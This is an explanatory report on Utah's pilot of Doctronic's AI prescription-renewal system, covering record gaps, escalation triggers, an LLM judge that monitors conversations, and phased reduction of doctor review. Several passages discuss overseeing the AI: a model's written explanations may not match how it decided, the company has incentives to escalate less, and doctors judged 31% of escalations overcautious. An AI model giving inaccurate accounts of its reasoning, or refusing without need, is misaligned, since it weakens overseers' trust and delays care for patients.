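The patient's own doctor gets no alert. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that Doctronic sends its renewal data to Surescripts, so a doctor whose records connect to that network could look up the renewal. Otherwise, the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

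Schedule B requires Doctronic to clearly identify every AI-generated renewal to the pharmacist. The label is supposed to add oversight, because a pharmacist who knows that AI generated an order can look at it more closely and send it back. Without the label, it would be hard for the pharmacist to tell, because the order carries a physician's name.

On an undated web page for pharmacies, Doctronic promises that renewals will arrive "just like any other prescription", with "no special action required". It does not mention a label there, though one could appear in the electronic prescription's field for notes to the pharmacist. A missing label would matter less in phase one, when a doctor has already approved the order, than later, when the pharmacist may be the first person to see the order.

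Doctronic also promised that its log of decision points would give "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". This is achievable if a fixed rule makes the decision, because the log can show, for example, that the patient reported bleeding and that the rule sent the case to a doctor. If a language model makes the decision, the promise may be too strong. The log can store the questions, the answers, the conclusion and any explanation the model wrote, but a model's explanation does not always accurately describe how it reached its conclusion.

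Schedule B does not specify who may read the log or how long Doctronic must keep it. The state and the reviewing doctors are the obvious readers. Patients have a weaker claim to see it, because the agreement exempts the AI from the telehealth duty to give them their medical records. Federal privacy law still applies under the agreement and may entitle them to some of the log.

### An invented example: 90 more days of lisinopril

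Robert, an invented patient, is 58, lives in Provo and has taken 20 mg of lisinopril every morning for three years. He has no refills left, and his doctor's next free appointment is in five weeks. He passes the identity and location checks, and his pharmacy record shows the same drug and dose. His answers are also invented, but the concerns in the last column are standard for lisinopril.

| Part | Robert's answer | What would count against a renewal |
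|---|---|---|
| Medication | One 20 mg tablet by mouth each morning | A different dose, or weeks without taking it |
| Reason for use | High blood pressure | A reason that does not fit the drug |
| Effectiveness | Home readings of about 126/78 | Readings that are still high, or very low |
| Side effects | None | A persistent dry cough, or fainting |
| Interactions | Also takes atorvastatin and vitamin D | Daily ibuprofen, potassium supplements or sacubitril-valsartan |
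| Recent changes and tests | No new illness; normal kidney and potassium test two months ago | New kidney disease, or no recent test |
| Allergies | None | Past swelling of the face, lips or tongue |
| Symptoms | No dizziness, chest pain or breathlessness | Dizziness on standing, or new chest pain |

The blood test matters because lisinopril leaves the body through the kidneys and can raise potassium. Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys. Sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug also on the list, can cause dangerous swelling if a patient takes it with lisinopril.

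Robert's answers are all reassuring, and the database search finds no serious conflict. The AI recommends 90 more days at the same dose. In phase one, a doctor reads and approves the case, and the prescription goes to Robert's pharmacy in Provo. If Doctronic follows Schedule B, the prescription is labeled as AI-generated, and the log contains Robert's answers and the steps that led to the recommendation.

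One different answer could change the result. If Robert said his lips had swollen last month, the AI should send him to a doctor immediately, because the next reaction could block his airway.

The decision is harder if the patient takes ibuprofen for a sore knee. Many people take it with lisinopril, and a doctor might renew the lisinopril and suggest another painkiller. The AI is not allowed to change his treatment, so it would have to either renew the prescription despite the drug interaction or escalate, and the public documents do not specify which.

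An old blood test would be another borderline case. According to ACDIS, when reviewing doctors did not agree with a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, to confirm it. If Robert's last test were two years old, the AI might recommend the renewal and the doctor might withhold it.

For a 34-year-old woman with the same readings, the most important question would be whether she was pregnant, because lisinopril can injure or kill a fetus. Schedule B has no separate part for pregnancy, which would presumably come under recent changes in health. A patient who had just found out she was pregnant might not think to mention it unless the AI asked directly.

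## What the system cannot see about a patient

Doctronic's AI relies on what patients tell it and on a list of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to them. The live service still worked this way in July 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The AI generally doesn't have the prescribing doctor's records. Doctors and pharmacists objected to this in the spring, and the Office of AI Policy considered in its 6 May memorandum whether to make the company obtain those records.

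### Fill records and health records

An electronic health record is the file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed what such a file may contain that a Surescripts record does not reliably include:

- laboratory results and how they have changed over time
- blood pressure and heart rate from past visits
- diagnoses, including some that the patient may not mention
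- allergies and bad reactions, even to a single dose
- notes from recent appointments, specialists and hospital stays
- the clinician's own concerns and plans, such as a suspicion that the patient is passing the drug to someone else

If a patient filled a prescription once and never again, the drug may not have suited them. But the pharmacy data would look the same whether the drug gave them a rash or they could not afford a refill.

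The record can also be out of date. Suppose a hospital doctor tells a patient to stop taking naproxen because it is damaging her kidneys. The hospital's discharge summary would include that instruction, but her old prescription might still look active in the pharmacy data. The name, drug and dose would all match, and a renewal would undo the doctor's decision.

The patient's answers in the chat have to make up for these gaps. They are a "patient-generated medical history", which the Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023) defines as data that the patient "creates, records, or gathers" and distinguishes from a medical record that a health professional creates.

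According to a summary in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May, the board's chair, Alan Smith, said that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose. Human doctors have the same problem with forgetful patients, but a doctor with the patient's file can compare it with what the patient says.

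### Four renewals where the missing information matters

All the drugs in these examples are on the October 2025 drug list. The clinical details come from standard US prescribing information and ordinary practice, and the patients are invented.

**Metformin and kidney function.** The kidneys clear metformin, a common diabetes tablet, from the body. If they are failing, the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare but often fatal excess of acid in the blood. Doctors therefore use a blood test at least once a year to estimate how well the kidneys filter. A healthy young adult scores about 90 or more. The doctor should reconsider metformin if the score is below 45, and the patient should not take it if the score is below 30.

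People can cross those thresholds without feeling ill. If a clinic measured a patient's score at 28 last week and she has not opened the message with the result, she can truthfully tell the AI that she feels well and has had her blood test. The pharmacy data would show that she collects her tablets on time. Everything the AI can see would support a renewal, even though she should stop taking the drug.

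High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so patients cannot judge it by how they feel. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, pointed out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more of the blood pressure drug lisinopril, while Doctronic's AI cannot.

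A home blood pressure monitor solves much of this problem, and several readings at home are often a better guide than one at a clinic. But Doctronic has not said publicly whether the AI requires a recent reading. Without one, it might keep renewing the same dose for a patient whose blood pressure is 170/100. Renewing it would still be safer than leaving the patient without tablets, so a doctor would probably renew the drug for a short time and arrange an appointment to adjust the treatment.

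**Sertraline and bipolar disorder.** A psychiatrist who diagnoses bipolar disorder in someone taking sertraline might stop the drug or add a mood stabilizer such as lithium, because of the risk of mania. The fill record would show the lithium only if the patient collected it. The patient might not want to disclose the diagnosis, and a person at the start of a manic episode may feel wonderful and report that sertraline is working better than ever.

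Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on Drug Topics' advisory board, told the publication that psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after "sudden extraordinary events" and that an AI was unlikely to accommodate this. The AI could ask about such events, but it would have to pass the patient to a doctor for any change of dose.

**Blood pressure drugs and pregnancy.** Lisinopril belongs to one of two related drug families that carry a prominent US warning about harm to the fetus. Thirteen of the 192 entries on the list contain a drug from these families, and a 90-day renewal lasts about as long as a trimester. A note from a prenatal visit would reveal the pregnancy to anyone who could read it, but asking the patient directly is the better safeguard because she may know from a home test before her records show it.

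The value of a health record therefore varies a lot. With metformin, the record may contain a fact that the patient doesn't know and so can't supply in a chat, while with pregnancy it is mostly a backup to asking the patient a good question.

### The argument that every renewal needs reassessment

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in its letter of 20 April that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The members argued that someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Otherwise patients may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

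The American College of Physicians added in June that a request for more of a drug may be a chance to spot a worsening illness. For example, a man who asks for nitroglycerin two months early may be having more chest pain, and he needs an urgent appointment more than a refill. The AI might catch that case from the fill dates, but it would be less likely to detect slowly worsening heart failure in a patient who refills everything on time.

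Taken literally, the board's claim goes too far, because many doctors are evidently comfortable with long gaps between assessments. A doctor who prescribes lisinopril with three refills has already let the patient go about a year without reassessment. Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published with the agreement, cites an American Medical Association article on how doctors can save two hours a day by renewing long-term prescriptions annually.

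But the board has a stronger point about the end of that year. A doctor sets the number of refills partly by judging how long the patient can safely go without a check, which is due when the refills run out. An AI renewal lets the patient go longer than the doctor chose, and how much longer depends on the unpublished limits on repeat renewals.

The AI reassesses patients by asking about side effects, interactions and how well the drug is working. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has received anecdotal feedback that it takes a more thorough history in some cases. The disagreement is about whether questions are enough without an examination, test results or past records. They probably are for cetirizine, an allergy tablet, but I don't think they can be for metformin unless someone also sees the kidney test.

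In phase one a doctor approves each renewal, but this helps only partly. The doctor may notice that a test result is missing and ask for it, as some reviewers have done, but approval does not itself supply the result. In November 2026 the Office of AI Policy posted draft legislation that would define a "meaningful review". A licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). It is hard to see how a provider could do that for metformin without knowing the patient's kidney function.

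### The state's reply

In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that people already get many prescriptions from clinicians who have no fuller record than Doctronic does. By 2021, about 96% of the relevant US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified electronic records, but their systems often do not connect. The office gave these examples:

- Emergency doctors often have no earlier relationship with the patient, and may rely on Surescripts or the patient's word for a medication history.
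- Telehealth services have for years renewed long-term drugs for people whose earlier records they typically cannot get.
- Covering clinicians approve queues of requests with little individual review.
- In most states, pharmacists who cannot reach the prescriber may supply more of a non-controlled drug from its dispensing history. Only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict this to declared emergencies.

Compulsory access to records would therefore hold the AI to a standard "not currently met by several conventional channels".

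This argument is reasonable about fairness but weaker about safety, because an AI with the same amount of information as a process that causes mistakes may cause similar ones. The office itself cites research linking emergency doctors' reliance on incomplete histories to prescription discrepancies, particularly in patients who take many drugs. It also says the queues are known to contribute to medication errors when patients move between care settings.

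The office then conceded that its comparison was "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". Emergency doctors can examine the patient and check vital signs, and they often prescribe only a short course. Urgent care clinicians can see how a patient looks and behaves, and pharmacists may know the customer. A text chat has no direct substitute for any of this.

The office also accepted that past records matter most for long-term illness, the pilot's main target. Whether a dose is still right depends on changes in the patient's kidneys, blood pressure, mood and other conditions. The office wrote that "neither a single Surescripts pull nor a single AI-mediated interaction reliably captures" such changes.

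Another weakness in the comparison with covering clinicians is that Doctronic's AI usually has no patient file to open. The Utah Administrative Code's *R156-1-602* (2018), the state's telehealth rule, refers to on-call and cross-coverage work "when the provider has access to patient records". A hurried covering doctor may not open the file, but can if a request looks odd.

The closest match to Doctronic is telehealth services that treat patients they don't know without having their medical records. The office cites a 2016 article about these services but gives no figures on how safe their renewals are.

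Refusing a renewal can be dangerous too. Some state laws on emergency refills are called Kevin's Law, after an Ohio man who died when he could not renew his insulin. The office cited estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable health spending. It noted that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

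Those totals include people who forget their tablets, cannot afford them or stop because of side effects. Faster renewals would help only some of them. Around March 2026, the office reported that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits from the pilot. Nau also doubted that the service would reach everyone who needed it. He told Drug Topics that most patients probably learn at the pharmacy that they have run out of refills, so the pharmacy may still contact their usual prescriber. He also said the service might not work for people without internet access or confidence with technology.

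### The three options

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out three ways to deal with the missing records:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| A. Records required | Retrieve the patient's health record, or get their agreement to a free telehealth appointment and then keep its own record | No AI renewal |
| B. Records encouraged | Recommend retrieving the record or booking a free appointment, on the patient's first or second visit to the platform | Record the reason and let the patient continue |
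| C. No change | Nothing new | The existing process continues |

Doctronic would retrieve records through a network such as those in the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a federally backed system that lets health organizations on different networks exchange files. Under option B, the recorded reasons for declining might include having no earlier provider, privacy concerns, a technical problem or seeing no medical need.

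The office objected to option A mainly because it would exclude people. It cited three estimates of the share of adults without a primary care provider: about 9.7% nationally from a federal survey, about 25% nationally from the health research organization KFF, and 22.1% in Utah from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. The federal figure may be much lower because the survey asked about a usual place to go for medical care.

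I don't think these figures show how many people option A would exclude. A patient without a retrievable record could still qualify by accepting the free appointment, so the option would exclude only those who also declined it. Everyone eligible for the pilot also has an existing prescription, so some clinician has treated them. But Doctronic may not be able to retrieve a patient's records even if the patient has a primary care provider. The office had no estimate of how many eligible patients have no retrievable record and would refuse an appointment.

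The office recommended option B. It argued that requiring records would add little safety because the drug list had exclusions and doctors were reviewing every renewal in phase one. Metformin is another gap in those exclusions, since the office cited it earlier in the memorandum as an example of a drug for which kidney results are relevant. The doctors' review is also designed to be temporary.

The office next argued that patients under option B would be in a similar position to patients who use other renewal channels. This relies on a comparison the office had just qualified by warning against treating emergency prescribing and renewing long-term drugs as interchangeable.

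The office also expected option B to produce useful evidence. It is not yet clear how safe AI renewals are in the general population, partly because people who choose to use the service may differ from those who don't. Keeping access broad would help the state find out, and the reasons patients gave for declining would show why records are hard to connect. But to learn whether the missing records led to worse decisions, the state would have to compare renewals with and without a health record, which the office did not propose.

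Option B is still better than no change, because some patients would agree and the AI or a doctor would have more information. But for drugs like metformin, the missing test is just as important when a patient refuses.

For a few drugs, the office proposed stricter rules that would supply some of the missing information:

- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel:** a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 to check kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug, and a physician review twice a year after that, on top of the laboratory values required before each renewal.
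- **Long-term prednisone:** a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterward, covering blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands, which can stop working properly during long steroid treatment.
- **Chlorthalidone:** a visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and blood salts, on top of the early blood test.

This comes close to option A for the laboratory tests, because a patient could not simply decline and continue. The office proposed nothing similar for metformin, lisinopril, levothyroxine or spironolactone and did not explain why.

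### Whether option B took effect

The state seems to have adopted some version of option B by June 2026. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the Medical Board, lists "Improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among enhancements to the pilot. This item probably refers to option B, because others on the list match proposals in the May memorandum, including clearer terms on liability, the removal of one drug and clearer procedures for certain others.

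The slides appear to come from the board's 18 June meeting. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day, Boyd described updates to the pilots and then long-term regulatory models, risks and benefits, which the slides also cover. The minutes do not describe the new requirements.

No amended agreement containing option B's wording appears to be public. The requirement could still be binding, because Boyd can amend Schedule B. The slides do not show when the requirement took effect, whether patients now see the recommendation, or how many have agreed to share their records.

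## When and how a case goes to a human doctor

After Doctronic's AI finishes its questions, it either recommends a renewal or sends the case to a doctor. Some requests end earlier because the system cannot confirm whose prescription it is.

### The possible outcomes of a request

In phase one, a doctor also checks the renewals that the AI recommends. These checks are not escalations, because the AI has already made a decision. In an escalation, the AI hands the decision to a doctor, who starts from the patient's answers and the pharmacy record.

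If the patient's name does not match the prescription, the request ends at technical support, and nobody considers whether the patient needs the drug. This is a nuisance for someone who wants an allergy tablet, but it could endanger a patient who has run out of a blood thinner, and no clinician will know unless that patient asks for a doctor.

Schedule B of the October 2025 agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, describes no case in which the AI refuses a renewal on medical grounds; only a doctor can do that. This is easy to miss because the agreement's reporting rules count requests as "accepted" or "denied" by the AI, and Fierce Healthcare described the escalated cases as denials. A doctor may have renewed the drug the same day for a patient whose request the AI "denied".

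### When the system escalates

Schedule B lists three automatic triggers:

- **Complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds".** A patient with heart failure and kidney disease who takes eleven drugs would probably qualify.
- **Conflicting information.** For example, a patient might report taking 10 mg of amlodipine when the pharmacy record shows 5 mg.
- **Signs of a drug-related problem.** Shaky, sweaty spells in someone who takes glipizide for diabetes could mean that the drug is pushing their blood sugar too low.

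A newer prescription in the Surescripts record also triggers an escalation, as does any case outside the clinical guidelines.

Doctronic has not published a threshold for any of these. In its FAQ, as of October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called the complexity limits "agreed thresholds". This suggests that the state has approved some, but the published contract contains none. The office also wrote that every clinical agreement defines the conditions that require a handover, but Doctronic's agreement defines them only in general terms.

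Utah's agreement with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric drugs, is more specific. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI must immediately hand over a patient if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy. Both companies are allowed to renew common antidepressants in the same class as sertraline. Doctronic's agreement does not mention suicidal thoughts, though its software may well stop for them too.

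Most escalated cases go to a licensed physician. In January 2026, Healthesystems reported that the live service referred uncertain cases to a doctor with a Utah license. Under Schedule B, a newer prescription goes to a "provider" licensed in Utah, who could be a nurse practitioner rather than a physician.

The agreement does not list what this doctor may do. The limits on the AI do not seem to apply to the doctor, since the state's FAQ says that a new prescription or a change of dose must come from a licensed physician. The doctor should be able to renew the drug, supply less of it, change the dose, order a test, refuse, or send the patient to be examined in person. However, the doctor will often be missing the same information as the AI. A video call lets the doctor see the patient and ask better questions, but it does not provide missing results, such as a recent kidney test.

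Neither the agreement nor Doctronic's July 2026 description of the service gives a response time. Doctronic advertises doctors around the clock and says a flagged patient is "automatically connected" to one, which could mean a video call within minutes or a place in a queue. The Axios reporter whose request the system refused in January was transferred to a video chat.

### When the patient asks for a doctor

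Patients can ask for a human doctor's review at any point and, according to the state's FAQ, don't have to give a reason. In Schedule B, Doctronic promised to present this option clearly throughout the process so that patients with complex concerns could reach ordinary care "without barriers".

Price may be one barrier. When asked in July about reaching a doctor, Doctronic offered a video visit for $39 or the patient's insurance copay. It did not say whether a doctor could instead read the request at no charge, which would be closer to the "review" in Schedule B. It also did not say who pays when the AI starts the escalation.

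In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that patients "in any active pilot" can request a free telehealth consultation at any hour. If that includes Doctronic's patients, it conflicts with the $39 charge. But the statement appears in a section about two other companies that diagnose and treat patients, so the office may have meant only those companies, in which case the free consultation doesn't apply to Doctronic's patients.

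A patient who asks for a doctor gets the same kind of help as one whom the AI escalates. Asking can catch problems that the questions miss, because a patient may feel that something is wrong without being able to say what. But the patient has to suspect a problem, and the woman in the metformin example, who feels well and has not opened her test result, has no reason to.

### When the pharmacist questions a renewal

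A pharmacist can send any AI-generated renewal back to a Doctronic physician. Under Schedule B, that physician must have a Utah license and specific training in the program, and pharmacists will have a direct way to contact the company's physician group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects the company to give pharmacists the original prescriber's details on request. That could help most, since the original prescriber may know why the patient takes the drug.

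The doctor who takes the pharmacist's call can explain, correct or cancel the renewal. In phase one, a Doctronic doctor has already approved the order, so the pharmacist is asking the company to reconsider its own doctor's decision. In the later phases, the call could be the first time any doctor looks at the case.

Pharmacists may know things that Doctronic doesn't, such as that a patient pays cash for another drug elsewhere or is short of breath at the counter. Doctronic counts them as "an additional layer of clinical oversight". However, the state says it designs these pilots "to change as little as possible about how a pharmacist works". If pharmacists do the same job as before, they provide the same check they already provided when a doctor made the decision.

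Schedule B does not specify how quickly Doctronic must answer a pharmacist or what happens to the patient's tablets in the meantime. Utah's emergency refill rule could allow a refill during the wait, but that would be a poor solution if the pharmacist is worried that the drug is harming the patient.

### The monitoring layer

In addition to the AI that talks to the patient, Doctronic promised a separate monitoring system. Schedule B describes two main parts.

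The first part checks for errors by the AI. It is supposed to detect, during the conversation, responses that depart from medical guidelines, and to correct inappropriate recommendations. It also includes the language model "judge" that reviews every conversation. Typically, a judge model receives the transcript and a list of criteria, then returns a score or a warning. For example, if a patient mentioned during a question about her dose that she was in the emergency room on Sunday, and the first model moved on without asking why, the judge could flag the omission.

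Schedule B does not say when such a warning comes or who reads it. A warning before the prescription goes out could stop the renewal. If it comes afterward, someone would have to call the pharmacy or the patient, and the warning would be more useful for finding patterns across many cases.

The second part is a "red flag" system for urgent risks. It should flag possible medication errors, dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse, and bring in a doctor immediately. Again, Schedule B sets no time limit for "immediately". It also doesn't mention emergency services, although a doctor on a video call can do little for a patient having a stroke except tell them to call 911. Doctronic's July description does tell people to call 911 in an emergency.

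Little else is public about how this works in practice. Doctronic has not named the second model or published its error rate. When the directors of the two state offices listed the pilot's safeguards for the Medical Board in an April 2026 letter from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, they did not mention the monitoring layer. The monthly reports have to include the number of alerts only if the state asks for it. The two companies that diagnose and treat patients must report their "hard-stop logs", which record each time a fixed rule blocked the AI.

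It is therefore possible that the monitoring layer works well, and also possible that parts of it are not running.

### An invented example: bruises on a patient taking apixaban

The May 2026 memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposes rules with a more precise escalation trigger for three blood thinners. Apixaban and rivaroxaban slow the chemical process that forms clots, and clopidogrel makes blood cells called platelets less sticky. All three prevent strokes or heart attacks but can cause serious bleeding.

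Elaine, an invented patient, is 74 and lives in Ogden. She takes apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. She has four days of tablets left. Her identity and prescription match, and she tells the AI that she feels fine.

Under the proposal, the AI would then have to ask a fixed set of questions about bleeding, including whether she has had black stools or small cuts that would not stop bleeding. Elaine answers no to those. But when the AI asks about unusual bruising, she mentions several large bruises on her arms and cannot remember bumping into anything. That answer alone is enough to send her to a doctor. Bruises are common with apixaban, but the AI is not allowed to discount them for that reason.

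The doctor asks whether she has hit her head or started any new medicines. She has been taking ibuprofen for her back since last week, which makes bleeding more likely. The doctor might tell her to stop the ibuprofen, order a blood count and a kidney test, and renew the apixaban for a short time while waiting for the results. If she also had black stools or a sudden severe headache, the doctor should send her to an emergency department.

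Simply refusing the renewal would be a mistake. The US prescribing information for apixaban has a prominent warning that stopping the drug early raises the risk of clots, including those that cause strokes. Elaine has four days of tablets left, so if a doctor took a week to respond, the missed doses could do her more harm than the bruises.

If she had answered no to every question and her laboratory values were current, the AI could have renewed her apixaban for 30 days. It would have repeated the bleeding questions before each later renewal, and her scheduled physician visits would have started with a kidney check at about day 90. The check matters because the right dose of apixaban depends partly on age, weight and the result of a kidney test, and can change as a patient gets older.

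The office did not name the laboratory tests or define "current". It also did not say whether the AI should escalate a patient with no results or simply stop, or whether Doctronic's own doctors could do the day 90 visit. The proposal leaves out ticagrelor, which works much like clopidogrel and is on the October 2025 drug list. Ticagrelor's US label carries a prominent warning about bleeding.

### The proposals for steroids and chlorthalidone

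The memorandum would also bar the AI from independently renewing short courses of steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone. It would require regular physician visits for long-term prednisone, the first at day 60, and an early blood test and a visit for chlorthalidone.

Doctors often prescribe steroids as a taper, lowering the dose every day or every few days until the patient stops. Methylprednisolone, for instance, comes in a six-day pack. Renewing the pack would restart a treatment that was supposed to end. Under the proposal, every course would need its own active prescription.

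Long-term prednisone is different because stopping it suddenly can be dangerous. The body may have reduced its own production of a hormone that prednisone replaces. If a patient misses the visit at day 60, the request should therefore go to a doctor rather than be blocked, but the office did not specify this.

It is also unclear which drugs these rules cover. The ban on renewing short courses applies to "corticosteroids, such as" the two named drugs, so it probably includes dexamethasone and prednisolone, which are also on the October 2025 list. The visit schedule, however, names only prednisone. The blood test for chlorthalidone does not apply to hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic on the same list, or to the stronger diuretics furosemide and torsemide.

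### Which proposals the state adopted

The only proposal in this group that the state has clearly adopted is the removal of flecainide, the drug for irregular heartbeats.

For the others, the best evidence is in the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board, which list "Clarification of process on certain drugs" among improvements to the pilot. The slides are undated but probably come from the Board's June 2026 meeting. The item probably refers to the rules for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone, because the memorandum proposed no other process changes for particular drugs. But the slides do not name the drugs or show which rules were kept.

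The state's FAQ suggests that Utah may have dropped the safeguards on bleeding questions, laboratory tests and visits. As of October 2026, its answer about changes to Doctronic's contract mentioned only the removal of two drugs and a new way of moving between phases. This isn't proof, because the memorandum asked Doctronic to document that the safeguards were in place, and the company could have done so without a change to the contract. But the public documents don't show whether the AI has to ask a patient who takes apixaban about bruises.

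### Escalating too often or too rarely

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask to renew apixaban, 100 of them report a bruise, and three of those 100 have dangerous bleeding. If the system sends everyone with a bruise to a doctor, it catches all three, but the other 97 wait for a review they did not need. If it escalates only bruises larger than a palm, perhaps 20 people wait, and one of the three with dangerous bleeding gets a renewal with no warning. Better questions can reduce both kinds of error, but with the same questions, the system will usually miss more harm if it escalates fewer people.

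Waiting for a renewal can also harm a patient's health. Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicines. His examples included patients who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, made the argument more carefully in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, whose abstract Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, posted in March 2026. Many patients face physical or cost barriers to visiting a doctor for a renewal, and Mello expected these to get worse with shortages of rural clinicians and cuts to public health coverage. When an escalation ends with "book an appointment", these patients face the same barriers again.

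Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board worried that if the AI escalated too rarely, patients would stay on the wrong treatment. This error is also harder to notice than a needless escalation, which the doctor who receives it can point out right away. A patient with slowly failing kidneys may not connect the harm to a renewal six months earlier.

The right threshold for escalating a case depends on the drug. A few days without cetirizine may mean sneezing, so escalating a doubtful case does little harm. With apixaban, an undetected bleed or a missed dose can be deadly, so a fast response from a doctor matters more than the exact threshold.

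So far the state has preferred caution. After five months of results, in which doctors judged 31% of escalations overly cautious, the Office of AI Policy wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The office added that less caution would eventually improve access, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen". Its preference is reasonable in phase one, when a doctor reads every case either way and a needless escalation adds relatively little delay. In later phases, a patient whose renewal the AI approves could have a prescription at the pharmacy within minutes, while an escalated patient would still wait for a doctor. A missed escalation would also become more dangerous, because no doctor would check the renewal before it went out.

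The state's FAQ makes this preference a rule. Companies must treat escalation "as the tool working correctly rather than as a failure", and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". Doctronic's October 2025 agreement has no such clause, and one of its performance measures is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. Once doctors stop reading every renewal, the company will also have a reason to escalate less because escalations will take up doctors' time and automatic renewals will not. If the patient pays $39 for the visit, the company could instead have a reason to escalate more.

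## The three phases from doctor approval to sampled review

A doctor who reads every renewal before it goes out has a good chance of catching the AI's mistakes. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, includes a plan to reduce that review in two steps. The state has since changed the rule for the first step, and published accounts differ on how much doctors would check after that step.

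### The original plan

In Schedule B, Doctronic tied the first two phases to a number of patients and listed what it would measure in all three, including concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewing doctor agrees with the AI.

| Phase | What doctors review | Length | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | Share of eligible requests the AI approves; concordance; share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system |
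| Two | Every renewal, after it has gone out | Next 1,000 patients | How often patients ask for a doctor; how often pharmacists do |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | No end point | Patient satisfaction; time from request to pharmacy |

Each phase keeps the measures from the one before. In phases one and two, the doctors also judge whether each decision was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for interactions, asked about symptoms, and reasoned from the answers. In phase three, Doctronic would analyze the escalated cases every quarter and review the system's performance and clinical outcomes every year. It promised to share the benchmarking results with the Medical Board.

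For patients, the biggest change comes at the start of phase two, when the AI can begin sending renewals straight to the pharmacy. A doctor who then finds a mistake has to reach the pharmacist or the patient before the patient takes the drug. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's April 2026 letter to the Medical Board, however, described only phase three as letting the AI renew prescriptions semi-autonomously.

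A doctor may have little time to review a prescription before the patient starts taking it. Pavelle told Fortune (2026) in January that it almost always took less than 30 minutes to get from the first chat to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy. If a doctor reads the case the next morning, the patient may already have taken the first tablet. The April letter includes a promise of a review "soon after" the prescription goes out, but the agreement sets no deadline.

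The prescription would still have a doctor's name on it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its FAQ, as of October 2026, that a physician approves every renewal "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. When approval comes through the protocol, the doctor has approved a procedure without approving the individual patient's renewal.

Around March 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it and Doctronic had agreed to collect the main safety data first and add economic and public health outcomes later. Starting with safety makes sense, but Utah could end the advance review before knowing how much patients gain from the service. The agreement also doesn't require figures on speed or satisfaction until phase three, so the state may have nothing to compare them with.

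### No pass mark for concordance

Schedule B calls these measures "benchmarks" but doesn't set a score that Doctronic has to reach on any of them. On a literal reading, the pilot would move to phase two after 250 patients whether the doctors had agreed with the AI 99% of the time or 80%. The text doesn't require the state to approve the move either, although the office could have imposed more safeguards or ended the pilot.

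State officials have since described a stricter process. The licensing division told the Medical Board in April that Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two can start. According to the October FAQ, a company advances only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement and "performs well against them", and the office must approve the move. Neither source gives a number for Doctronic. The office may have set one privately, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the pilot is ready to advance.

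The agreement's separate concordance rates for approvals and denials are more useful than a single combined rate, because a program could meet a combined pass mark without catching any of the requests doctors would deny. If doctors would approve 95 out of 100 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time but miss all five patients who needed something else.

Concordance also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether a doctor wants a more recent blood test before renewing a cholesterol drug or has noticed that two drugs could kill the patient if taken together. To address this, the state has each disagreement reviewed again and graded for risk with a published scoring method. That helps, but the state has not published how many disagreements, or how serious a disagreement, would keep the pilot in phase one.

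### The 95% rule for newer pilots

Utah has set a number for its "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI can evaluate a patient and start treatment. The FAQ applies this label to Nolla Health's acne service and to Expect Fitness, which provides physical therapy exercises. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes three stages for these pilots:

- **Before sending:** two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription from the AI.
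- **After sending:** doctors review the prescriptions weekly. A pilot can apply for this stage only after reaching at least 95% concordance, with no missed "hard stops", across hundreds of cases.
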